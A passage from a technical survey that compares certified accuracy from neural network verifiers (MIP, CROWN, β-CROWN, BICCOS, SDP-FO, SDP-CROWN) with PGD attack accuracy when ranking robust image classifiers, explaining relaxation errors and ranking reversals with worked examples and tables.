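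Tight values of l and u reduce this slack. If the only known bounds on x were −1 and 1, the permissive version would allow outputs up to 0.55. Interval arithmetic computes bounds quickly by taking the worst case for each input separately, as in the example. These bounds are exact in the first layer, where pixels vary independently, but loose in later layers. For example, if two units always produce the same output, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic puts their difference between −0.2 and 0.2, although it is always 0. A linear program that covers all the earlier layers gives tighter bounds but takes longer.

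Tjeng and colleagues therefore tighten the bounds progressively. They apply interval arithmetic to every unit and run the linear program only where the sign of the input is still uncertain. On one MNIST network this cut the average time per image from 7.8 seconds to 3.5. Replacing the separate values for l and u with a single symmetric bound, as some earlier encodings had done, raised the average to 4,598 seconds.

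### Five MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their verifier on all 10,000 MNIST test images, with a solver limit of 1,200 seconds per image. Three of the five networks tested at ε = 0.1 came from certified training, two with a bound based on linear programming and one with a bound based on semidefinite programming. The other two came from adversarial training. The table below shows accuracies, calculated by subtracting the paper's error rates from 100. The middle column of figures also accounts for the adversarial examples that the solver found.

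| Network | Accuracy under PGD | After the solver's adversarial examples | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large CNN, certified training (linear) | 97.38 | 97.27 | 97.26 |
| Small CNN, adversarial training | 95.90 | 95.79 | 92.79 |
| Small CNN, certified training (linear) | 95.89 | 95.62 | 95.62 |
| Two hidden layers, adversarial training | 90.97 | 90.26 | 90.26 |
| One hidden layer, certified training (semidefinite) | 88.49 | 85.64 | 69.19 |

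Two of the networks have no undecided images, so their true robust accuracies on the test set are exactly 95.62% and 90.26%. The large CNN has one undecided image.

PGD and certified accuracy put nine of the ten pairs in the same order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.8. All nine are resolved pairs, so their order is proved for these images. The network with one hidden layer has a gap of 19 points, but this doesn't change the ranking because the network is already last under PGD. With a similar gap, any of the top three networks would have dropped to fourth place under verification.

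The exception is the pair of small CNNs. The adversarially trained one has 0.01 points higher accuracy under PGD (one image in 10,000) but 2.83 points lower certified accuracy. The network from certified training is robust on exactly 9,562 images. The adversarially trained network is robust on at least 9,279 and at most 9,579, with 300 undecided. It is the more robust of the two if at least 284 of those 300 are safe, and the less robust if fewer than 283 are.

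The choice of solver could also have changed this comparison. With GLPK, a free solver, the certified accuracy of the small CNN from certified training fell from 95.62% to 92.70%, slightly below the commercial solver's result for its adversarially trained counterpart. Comparing certified accuracies from papers that used different solvers risks an error of this size.

These results only weakly support the survey's claim, which concerns empirical defences. Only two of the five networks have such a defence, so there is only one pair to compare. Their order is settled, since the small CNN's certified accuracy of 92.79% exceeds the other network's 90.97% under PGD, but the two differ in architecture and training budget (0.1 and 0.15). Both were also trained with an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. Tjeng and colleagues found that having many zero weights makes a network easier to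 verify, so the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD may well be larger for ordinary adversarial training.

### Why the same architecture took 39 times longer

The solver averaged 3.5 seconds per image on the small CNN from certified training and 136 seconds on the adversarially trained version of the same architecture. For each network, the next table gives the average number of unstable units per image and the average number of classes that the bounds ruled out before the main search. The bounds rule out a class when its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some other class.

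| Network | Units | Unstable units | Classes ruled out | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large CNN, certified (linear) | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |
| Small CNN, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
| Small CNN, certified (linear) | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Two hidden layers, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| One hidden layer, certified (semidefinite) | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |

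The total number of units predicts verification time poorly. The large CNN has ten times as many units as the adversarially trained small CNN but took a third of the time to verify. The number of unstable units matters more, and the adversarially trained small CNN has 4.5 times as many of these as the small CNN from certified training. On both small CNNs, the solver settled at least half of the images without splitting. The difference in time between the two comes from the hardest images. At the 99th percentile, the solver worked through one subproblem on the network from certified training and 20,195 on the adversarially trained one.

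The stability that certified training produces is specific to the training budget. In the small CNN given certified training at a budget of 0.1, the number of unstable units rises sharply above 0.102. Tjeng and colleagues found no such jump in the other two networks they examined this way. Testing the same networks at a slightly larger budget than the one used in training could therefore change their ranking by certified accuracy.

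*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) finds that the share of unstable units, combined with other properties of the network, still helps explain timeouts in more recent verifiers.

#### Deleting small weights

Another experiment in the same paper shows how much certified accuracy can depend on how easy a network is to verify. Tjeng and colleagues took the network with one hidden layer, set its smallest weights to zero, rescaled the rest, and verified the modified network.

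| Weights set to zero (hidden layer, output layer) | Accuracy on unaltered images | After adversarial examples found | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.82 | 85.64 | 69.19 | 16.45 |
| 50%, 25% | 95.78 | 85.40 | 74.75 | 10.65 |
| 80%, 25% | 95.78 | 84.97 | 81.74 | 3.23 |
| 90%, 25% | 95.07 | 82.03 | 81.24 | 0.79 |

Deleting 80% of the hidden layer's weights raised certified accuracy by 12.6 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 0.7 points. Five of the six pairs among these four versions rank in opposite orders on the two measurements, for a tau of −0.67. None of the pairs is resolved. Some of the decline under attack may be an artefact, since a solver that times out less often finds more adversarial examples as well as more proofs. These four versions are not realistic competing defences, but a researcher who prunes only one of the networks being compared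 could easily create the same disagreement by accident.

### PGD misses more at larger budgets

The results for the small CNN with certified training also provide a check on PGD, because the solver finished every image at four budgets. Each row below is for a separate network with that architecture, trained for the budget shown.

| Budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
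|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 95.77 | 90.46 | 89.32 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 88.60 | 77.30 | 74.21 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 73.87 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 43% |

The last column covers images that the network classifies correctly until someone perturbs them. At a budget of 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.22% of all test images, although errors exist for 48.98%. PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the allowed region.

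These misses affect rankings only if they differ between networks, and at a budget of 0.3 they do. The large CNN from certified training had 80.30% accuracy under PGD and the small one had 77.30%, a lead of 3 points. The large network's true robust accuracy is between 75.81% and 75.88%, and the small one's is exactly 74.21%, so the true lead is about 1.6 points. The PGD results put the two networks in the right order but almost doubled the margin. If the lead under PGD had been only 1 point, the same misses would have made the order wrong.

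### Exact distances to the nearest adversarial example

A verifier can also find the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer. It checks one perturbation budget, then a larger or smaller one depending on the result, until it finds the threshold. Researchers can then compare this threshold with the size of the perturbation that an attack finds, which can never be smaller.

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared an attack with the exact minimum on a fully connected MNIST network with 24 units in each hidden layer. For each of ten digits and each of the nine wrong classes, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation instead of staying within a fixed budget. They then used Reluplex, a complete verifier that Tjeng and colleagues later outpaced by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to find the smallest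 perturbation that produced the wrong class. Where Reluplex finished, the minimum ℓ∞ distance was about 12% shorter than the attack's on average, and in individual cases it was often 30% or 40% shorter.

They compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on the 35 problems that Reluplex solved for both.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance found by the attack | 0.042 | 0.18 | 4.3 |
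| Average minimal distance | 0.039 | 0.165 | 4.2 |

The attack and the exact method give very similar estimates of how much adversarial training helped. The improvement on these images is certain, so no later attack can overturn it. But the difference between the two networks is fourfold, so even an attack with much larger errors would have ranked them correctly.

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) made the comparison on a far larger scale. They trained 18 networks of about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, using three architectures each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and three training methods: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training modified to make verification easier. For more than 2,200 images per dataset, they ran seven attacks, kept the shortest distance at which any of them found an adversarial example, and computed the exact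 shortest distance with Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. The process took about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster. A faster version of the attacks, run without the verifier, took about 8 hours on one desktop computer and was almost as accurate.

The combined attacks overestimated the average distance by 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. PGD alone overestimated it by 11% and 19%. Marro and Lombardi also report that the attack distances predict the exact ones with an R² above 0.99. That R² is measured across images within a single network, so it doesn't directly show whether attacks rank networks correctly.

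With all seven attacks, the overestimates for individual networks ranged from 1.5% to 8.8% on MNIST and from 0.3% to 4.4% on CIFAR-10. Attacks can reverse the order of two networks only if they overestimate the weaker one's distance by enough to cancel the true difference. The combined attacks can therefore have misranked two of the MNIST networks only if their true average distances were within about 7% of each other, or about 4% for CIFAR-10. On all six architectures, the overestimate was 1 to 4 percentage points larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training, so the attacks slightly exaggerated the benefit of the defence.

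These figures exclude images for which the solver did not reach an exact answer, which made up 12% of the total on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. For one CIFAR-10 architecture, the share was over 40% under both ordinary and adversarial training. The excluded images are presumably harder, so the attacks may do worse on them.

Exact verifiers can also give wrong answers in practice. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, several verifiers reported adversarial examples where none could exist when the budget was 99.9% of the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. Such errors would distort a ranking by accuracy only if many images had their nearest adversarial example almost exactly at the chosen budget.

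### What complete verifiers can handle now

The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 units, and the solver timed out on only 0.31% of its images. But that network had been through certified training for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and classified only 27% of unaltered images correctly. Verifiers have improved a great deal since, but *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes complete verifiers as struggling to scale. The mixed-integer encoding remains in use. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification contest, applies it to smaller networks and uses faster bounds and case-splitting for the rest.

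One set of problems in that contest uses two networks for CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. The networks have 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters and were trained with a bound from the same family as the verifier's. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these problems and filtered out the easiest images. Their verifier settled 80% of the remaining 200, within 100 seconds each. The contest's largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of the problems for it let the attacker change only a single pixel, so parameter counts can overstate what verifiers can do. The adversarially trained networks are much smaller. The contest's vision transformers, image classifiers trained mainly with PGD, have about 70,000 parameters, and their problems use a budget of only 1/255.

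Ladner and colleagues also report results for six convolutional networks from a recent certified training method. The networks form three pairs, each with a standard and a wider version of one design. α,β-CROWN checked each network on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and left between 1.3% and 14.3% of the images undecided. Adding the undecided share to certified accuracy gives the accuracy after the verifier's own search for errors.

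| Dataset and budget | Standard: after search | Standard: certified | Wider: after search | Wider: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.62 | 66.04 | 74.61 | 60.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.83 | 35.49 | 35.92 | 34.60 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 30.17 | 27.81 | 32.36 | 28.35 |

The two measurements agree on the better network at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. At 2/255, the standard network leads by 5.8 points on certified accuracy, but the wider one leads by 2.0 points after the search for adversarial examples. The verifier timed out on 658 images for the standard network and 1,433 for the wider one. So a difference in width can make the gap between the two measurements differ enough from one network to the other to reverse their order, even when both networks come from the same certified training method and the verifier has more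 than 16 minutes per image.

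## The same adversarially trained networks under successively tighter verifiers

When certified accuracy and accuracy under attack rank networks differently, the verifier may be too loose or the attack may be missing adversarial examples. A tighter verifier should move the certified order towards the attack order in the first case, but there is no reason to expect that in the second. Dathathri and colleagues trained six CIFAR-10 networks in 2020 without doing anything to make them easier to verify. Later papers ran newer verifiers on the same networks, which allows a direct check.

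### The triangle relaxation

The cheapest of these verifiers approximate each ReLU unit on its own. Take an unstable unit y = max(0, x) with an input between l and u. The graph of y against x is a line with a bend at 0. Linear inequalities cannot describe the bend, so the verifier accepts every point in the triangle between the bent graph and the straight line that joins its ends:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

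The mixed-integer encoding gives the same triangle when its binary variable can take any value from 0 to 1. The error is largest at x = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle includes every value from 0 to −ul/(u − l).

Suppose an attacker can change two pixels by amounts p and q, each between −0.1 and 0.1. Two units compute y₁ = max(0, p + q) and y₂ = max(0, p − q), and the margin of the correct class is 0.25 − y₁ − y₂. If both outputs are positive, they add up to 2p, which is at most 0.2. If only one is positive, it is also at most 0.2. The margin is therefore always at least 0.05, so no attack within these limits can change the classification.

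The triangle relaxation cannot prove this. Both inputs range from −0.2 to 0.2, so the upper edges of the two triangles are y₁ ≤ (p + q + 0.2)/2 and y₂ ≤ (p − q + 0.2)/2. Adding these gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ p + 0.2, and this bound reaches 0.3 when p is 0.1. The verifier can only guarantee that the margin is at least −0.05, so it leaves the image undecided.

These errors add up over units. If a margin is the sum of ten such terms, each with its own two pixels, its true minimum is 0.5, but the triangles give a lower bound of only −0.5. The errors also grow from layer to layer. Suppose a unit in the next layer has the input y₁ + y₂ − 0.25. That input never rises above −0.05, so the unit is always off. But the verifier computes an upper limit of 0.05 and has to treat the unit as unstable, which adds another triangle and another error.

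A linear program can find the worst point that all the triangles allow, but this is slow. CROWN, a widely used bound-propagation method, is faster. It replaces the two lower sides of each triangle with a single line, y ≥ αx, where α is any number from 0 to 1. It then works backwards from the margin, substituting one line for each unit, until it has a linear function of the pixels. The minimum of this function over an ℓ∞ budget is its value at the original image minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients.

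### The convex relaxation barrier

For a single ReLU, the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this limits a family of verifiers, including CROWN. None of them can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the triangle for every unit and computes every unit's range in the same way. Some verifiers work with the dual problem instead, where they assign a penalty to violating each constraint and any choice of penalties gives a valid bound. The paper proved that the best penalties give exactly the same bound as that linear program.

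They then computed the limit on real networks, which meant solving separate linear programs for every unit. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows accuracies in per cent, converted from the paper's error rates. The MNIST networks have two hidden layers of 100 units, and each network was adversarially trained for the budget shown.

| Budget | PGD | Mixed-integer solver, one-hour limit | Best possible linear program | Fast approximation |
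|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 95.83 | 94.22 | 89.96 | 86.60 |
| 0.05 | 93.94 | 88.62 | 76.71 | 66.91 |
| 0.1 | 84.14 | 65.63 | 38.41 | 28.66 |

At a perturbation radius of 0.1, the best linear program certifies about 10 points more accuracy than the fast approximation, but the result is still 46 points below accuracy under PGD. Further work on single-unit relaxations could not have closed that gap.

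The barrier also distorts comparisons between training methods. A network with the same architecture but certified training has a true robust accuracy of exactly 85.55% at 0.1. The mixed-integer solver bounds the adversarially trained network's accuracy between 65.63% and 83.75%, so certified training is ahead by at least 1.8 points and at most 19.9. The best linear program gives the correct order but shows certified training ahead by 44 points, and most of that lead is an artefact of the relaxation.

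### What the semidefinite relaxation adds

One way past the barrier is to consider units together. The semidefinite relaxation starts from an exact description of the ReLU:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y(y − x) = 0.

The last condition forces y to equal either 0 or x. It contains products of unknowns, which make the problem hard, so the relaxation replaces each product with its own variable and collects these variables in a matrix. If the entries were actual products, the square of any weighted sum of the unknowns, computed from the matrix, would be non-negative. The relaxation keeps this requirement, called positive semidefiniteness, but drops the requirement that the entries be products.

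This is enough to certify the image in the example. The squares of the two inputs, (p + q)² and (p − q)², add up to 2p² + 2q², which is at most 0.04, so the inputs cannot both be far from zero. The two separate triangles do not include this constraint. The semidefinite relaxation limits y₁ + y₂ to 0.1 + 0.1√2, about 0.241, which leaves a guaranteed margin of 0.009. Salman and colleagues note, however, that the triangle can be tighter than the semidefinite relaxation when a layer has only one unit.

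Dathathri and colleagues estimate that standard solvers for such problems need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 units. Their verifier, SDP-FO, works on the dual problem and needs memory only in proportion to the number of units. It improves the dual variables by gradient steps and can stop at any point, because any feasible values give a sound bound. It is still slow, taking up to three hours on a graphics processor for one problem on a convolutional network.

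Certified accuracy also depends on the ranges l and u that the verifier starts from. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, SDP-FO certified 83.0% of the images with ranges from interval arithmetic and 91.2% with ranges from CROWN. The network's accuracy under PGD was 93.4%.

### The reversal on CIFAR-10

Dathathri and colleagues measured four CIFAR-10 networks on the same 500 images at a perturbation budget of 2/255. CNN-A has about 200,000 parameters and 10,000 units. CNN-B is wider, with about 2 million parameters and 20,000 units. In the network names, "Adv" means ordinary adversarial training, and "Mix" means training that gives equal weight to perturbed and unperturbed images. The ending "-4" means the network was trained with a perturbation budget of 4.4/255 instead of 2.2/255.

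| Network | PGD | SDP-FO | Linear program | Gap under SDP-FO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B-Adv | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 | 31.2 |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 62.0 | 46.0 | 20.4 | 16.0 |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 55.6 | 47.8 | 26.8 | 7.8 |
| CNN-A-Mix | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 | 13.4 |

CNN-B-Adv ranks first under PGD and last under SDP-FO. Four of the six pairs of networks are discordant, so Kendall's tau is −0.33. The linear program certifies far fewer images than SDP-FO but ranks the networks in the same order. These results don't establish which network in any pair is more robust, because the highest certified accuracy, 47.8%, is below the lowest accuracy under attack, 53.0%. All four networks have empirical defences, so the 2022 survey's claim covers this comparison, and the survey cites this paper in support.

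The MNIST results in the same paper fit the claim much better. These five networks faced a budget of 0.1, again on 500 images.

| Network | Training | PGD | SDP-FO | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | Adversarial | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 |
| MLP-Adv | Adversarial | 93.4 | 91.0 | 26.6 |
| MLP-SDP | Certified | 86.4 | 85.2 | 39.5 |
| MLP-Adv-B | Adversarial | 84.0 | 79.2 | 33.2 |
| MLP-LP | Certified | 81.2 | 80.2 | 79.4 |

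SDP-FO agrees with PGD on eight of the ten pairs, and all eight are resolved. The linear program agrees with PGD on only one.

| Networks | SDP-FO: concordant / discordant | Linear program: concordant / discordant |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all four | 2 / 4 (tau −0.33) | 2 / 4 (tau −0.33) |
| MNIST, all five | 8 / 2 (tau 0.60) | 1 / 9 (tau −0.80) |
| MNIST, three adversarially trained | 2 / 1 (tau 0.33) | 0 / 3 (tau −1.00) |

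SDP-FO's proofs establish the order of eight pairs of networks, and the linear program puts seven of those eight in the wrong order. The linear program's certificates are all valid, but ranking these networks by them is misleading. The ranking mostly reflects how well each network's training suited linear programs, and it puts MLP-LP first by 40 points although that network is last under PGD.

A linear program with better starting ranges would have certified more. Dathathri and colleagues reported 2.2% on CNN-B-Adv, and Wang and colleagues later certified between 14.5% and 21.5% with linear programs, depending on the ranges. The papers used different images, but that cannot account for such a large difference.

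The 2020 paper also gives the wrong certified accuracy for mixed-integer programming on MLP-Adv-B. Its figure of 34.4% is the certified error rate that Salman and colleagues reported for this network (34.37%). The correct accuracy is 65.6%, so SDP-FO's advantage there is about 14 points instead of 45. This correction doesn't change the rankings above.

### Splitting units with β-CROWN

Branch and bound removes the relaxation error by dividing the problem into cases. In the two-pixel example, the verifier can first split on the sign of p + q. If p + q is negative, y₁ is 0 and y₂ is at most 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.05 and this case is safe. If p + q is positive, y₁ equals p + q exactly, but the triangle for y₂ still allows a total of 0.3 when p and q are both 0.1. The verifier then splits this case on the sign of p − q, and the total is at most 0.2 in both halves. The verifier has now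 proved the image safe using three cases. The first split did not improve the worst bound, which helps explain why larger networks may need thousands of splits.

Each split also provides information, such as p + q ≥ 0, that should tighten the bounds in that case. A linear program can include this inequality directly, but CROWN cannot. Wang and colleagues designed β-CROWN to include it through a multiplier, β. For example, the verifier might need the minimum of p + 2q, with p and q between −0.1 and 0.1. Without the split, the minimum is −0.3. β-CROWN subtracts β(p + q) from the function, for some β of at least 0. Wherever p + q ≥ 0, this can only lower the function, so the minimum of the new function is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, only q is left, and its minimum of −0.1 is the exact answer for this case.

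Wang and colleagues proved that, with the best α and β, β-CROWN gives the same bounds as a linear program that includes all the split constraints and starts from the same ranges. It also runs on a graphics processor, which can handle many cases at once. On one set of CIFAR-10 problems, β-CROWN examined about 208,000 cases per problem and took 118 seconds on average. An older branch-and-bound verifier that used linear programs examined about 1,000 cases and took 2,368 seconds. Most runs finish or time out before splitting every unstable unit.

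Later verifiers add cutting planes to β-CROWN. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every true output satisfies but some points in the relaxation do not. In the example, the cutting plane y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.2 would certify the image without any splitting. GCP-CROWN (2022) accepts general cutting planes. BICCOS, the verifier in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), infers more of them from the branch-and-bound search.

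### The order under each verifier

The next table gives the certified accuracy of all six CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. The first four columns of certified accuracies come from Wang and colleagues, who used 200 test images. PRIMA is a verifier that relaxes several ReLUs jointly. The GCP-CROWN and BICCOS figures come from the BICCOS paper, which probably used the same 200 images, since its PGD accuracies match Wang and colleagues' on every network.

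| Network | CROWN | Best of three linear programs | PRIMA | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 46.5 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 48.5 | 50.5 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| CNN-A-Mix | 23.5 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 41.5 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CNN-A-Adv | 35.5 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.0 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
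| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 49.5 |

The first two columns show the barrier. The linear programs gained at most 1.5 points over CROWN, although they took minutes per image and CROWN took less than a second. The larger improvements come from verifiers that treat units jointly or split them.

The certified order moves steadily towards the PGD order. In the next table, each list runs from the highest certified accuracy to the lowest.

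| Verifier | Order | Concordant / discordant / tied | Tau | Resolved pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | B-Adv-4, A-Adv-4, A-Mix-4, A-Adv, A-Mix, B-Adv | 6 / 9 / 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Linear program | Same as CROWN | 6 / 9 / 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| PRIMA | B-Adv-4, A-Mix-4, A-Adv-4, A-Adv, B-Adv, A-Mix | 8 / 7 / 0 | 0.07 | 3 |
| β-CROWN | B-Adv-4, A-Mix-4, B-Adv, A-Adv-4, A-Adv, A-Mix | 10 / 5 / 0 | 0.33 | 5 |
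| GCP-CROWN | B-Adv-4, A-Mix-4, B-Adv, A-Adv, A-Adv-4, A-Mix | 11 / 4 / 0 | 0.47 | 7 |
| BICCOS | B-Adv-4, A-Mix-4, B-Adv, A-Adv, then A-Adv-4 and A-Mix tied | 11 / 3 / 1 | 0.53 | 10 |
| PGD | B-Adv, B-Adv-4, A-Mix-4, A-Mix, A-Adv, A-Adv-4 | | | |

These tables omit SDP-FO because its figures come from different images, and one figure looks doubtful. The 2020 paper gives CNN-A-Adv a certified accuracy of 39.6%, reportedly measured on 100 images, but accuracy on 100 images can only be a whole percentage. CNN-A-Mix has the same figure, and the linear program's accuracy is also identical for the two networks, so this may be a copying error.

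In 2020, SDP-FO ranked four pairs of networks in the opposite order to PGD. The newer BICCOS proofs settle two of these pairs, CNN-B-Adv against CNN-A-Mix and CNN-B-Adv-4 against CNN-A-Mix-4, and the PGD order was correct for both. In the first pair, BICCOS certifies CNN-B-Adv on 109 of the 200 images, while CNN-A-Mix survives attack on 106. This proves that CNN-B-Adv leads by at least three images on this sample, but the margin is too small to tell us much about other images.

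The other two reversals remain, and both involve CNN-B-Adv. Its true robust accuracy on the sample is between 54.5% and 65.0%, a range that contains the entire intervals for CNN-B-Adv-4 (62.0% to 63.5%) and CNN-A-Mix-4 (56.0% to 57.5%), so it could rank first, second or third among the six. Another 7 proofs among its 21 undecided images would place it above CNN-A-Mix-4, and 19 would place it above CNN-B-Adv-4. Seven more successful attacks would place it below CNN-B-Adv-4. It is therefore still unproven that CNN-B-Adv, which ranks first under PGD, is the most robust network.

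The remaining disagreement, between CNN-A-Mix and CNN-A-Adv, may be due to the choice of images. CNN-A-Mix's accuracy under PGD is 3 points higher on these 200 images, but in the 2020 paper, which used a different sample, CNN-A-Adv's accuracy under attack is 0.8 points higher. More images are needed to establish which network is more accurate under attack before checking whether verification gives the same order.

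On four of the six networks, the accuracy certified by BICCOS is within 1.5 points of the accuracy under PGD, so PGD can have missed adversarial examples on at most three of the 200 images. Most of the large gaps in the earlier results therefore came from the verifiers. The effect is larger on an MNIST network that these papers share, tested at a budget of 0.3. CROWN certified 1.0% of its images, β-CROWN 70.5% and BICCOS 75.5%, while accuracy under PGD was 76.5%.

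### Why width and the training budget change the gap

Four of the networks differ only in architecture and training budget, so comparing them separates the effects of the two. The table gives each network's gap in percentage points.

| Network | Training budget | CROWN | β-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 2.2/255 | 14.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 4.4/255 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
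| CNN-B-Adv | 2.2/255 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 10.5 |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 4.4/255 | 20.0 | 9.5 | 1.5 |

Under CROWN and β-CROWN, the wider architecture has a gap about two and a half to three times as large as the narrower one with the same training. This is unsurprising because a wider layer usually has more unstable units, each with its own triangle relaxation, and every unit in the next layer adds up relaxation errors from more inputs. Branch and bound then has more units to split. Better verifiers reduce the effect but don't remove it. Dathathri and colleagues saw the effect with SDP-FO too, and in preliminary experiments the gap kept growing with network size.

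Doubling the training budget roughly halves the gap under CROWN and β-CROWN. Dathathri and colleagues report that this holds across verification methods but do not say why. Plausibly, a network trained to withstand changes of 4.4/255 responds less to changes of 2/255. Fewer of its units should then change sign within the tested region, and the images it classifies correctly should have larger margins, so that even a fairly loose bound stays above zero. The larger budget also lowers CNN-B's accuracy on unaltered images from 80.3% to 72.0%. Mixed training instead raises CNN-A's accuracy on unaltered images from 68.7% to 74.2% at the smaller training budget, but widens β-CROWN's gap from 6.0 points to 11.5.

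Together these effects explain why CNN-B-Adv fell from first place to last, since it is the only one of the original four networks that combines the wide architecture with the small training budget. On the 200 images, it leads CNN-B-Adv-4 by 1.5 points under PGD, but even with BICCOS the gap between its PGD and certified accuracy is 9 points larger. The certified order would match the PGD order only if that difference fell below 1.5 points. When two defences are trained for different budgets but tested at the same one, certified accuracy is likely to favour the one trained for the larger budget, regardless of which is more robust.

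### The ℓ2 norm

All of these results use the ℓ∞ norm, and a verifier that is tight there can be very loose in another norm. Bound propagation treats each input separately, which suits an ℓ∞ budget because each input has its own limit. An ℓ2 budget limits all the changes jointly, so if one input changes by the full amount, no other can change at all. To construct its lines, bound propagation encloses the ℓ2 ball in a box whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where n is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, this factor is about 55.

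*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a network with two inputs computes −|x₁ − x₂| over the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around (1, 1). The true minimum is −√2 (about −1.41), but bound propagation gives −2, the value at a corner of the box enclosing the ball. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the lines that bound propagation produces and uses a semidefinite relaxation to recompute their offsets for the ball itself, which in this example gives exactly −√2. The method needs one extra parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite relaxation would need about n² for a layer of n units.

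Chiu and colleagues tested nine networks on 200 images each. Two have the same architectures as CNN-A and CNN-B but are different networks, because the researchers retrained all nine to limit how much the output can change for a given ℓ2 change in the input. Five CIFAR-10 networks have the same perturbation budget, 24/255, so they can be ranked against each other.

| Network | PGD | SDP-CROWN | β-CROWN |
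|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B | 59.5 | 49.5 | 3.0 |
| CNN-A | 55.5 | 49.0 | 20.0 |
| ConvSmall | 52.5 | 43.5 | 17.5 |
| ConvDeep | 50.5 | 46.0 | 30.5 |
| CNN-C | 47.0 | 42.5 | 35.5 |

SDP-CROWN ranks nine of the ten pairs in the same order as PGD, for a tau of 0.8. β-CROWN, with up to 300 seconds of branch and bound per image, matches PGD on one pair, for a tau of −0.8. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS give the same order as β-CROWN. SDP-CROWN's proofs establish that CNN-A and CNN-B are each more robust than CNN-C, but β-CROWN ranks both pairs the wrong way round. The verifiers that brought the ℓ∞ rankings closer to PGD almost reverse PGD's order here. The five networks differ in architecture but share one training method, so comparing them tests the measurements more than it tests any defence.

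SDP-CROWN's certified accuracy is within 10 points of PGD accuracy on eight of the nine networks, and within 5 on four of them. The exception is a small fully connected MNIST network with a perturbation budget of 1.0, where PGD accuracy is 54% and SDP-CROWN certifies 32.5%. On that network, GCP-CROWN certifies 41% and a full semidefinite relaxation certifies 53%, so nearly all of SDP-CROWN's gap comes from the verifier. The full relaxation took about 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the other eight networks.

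## Binarised networks and other cases where the attack is the loose side

Most of the disagreement between the two rankings in the previous section came from loose verifiers, but the attack can also be the loose side. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, by Jia and Rinard, reports exact robust accuracies for convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, obtained with a verifier that decided almost every image. PGD ranked several of these networks in the wrong order.

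### Why a solver can decide every image

In a binarised network, each weight is −1 or 1 and each unit outputs 0 or 1. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. Suppose a unit has weights 1, −1 and 1 on inputs a, b and c, and outputs 1 when a − b + c is at least 1. This is the same as requiring at least two of three conditions to hold: a is 1, b is 0, c is 1.

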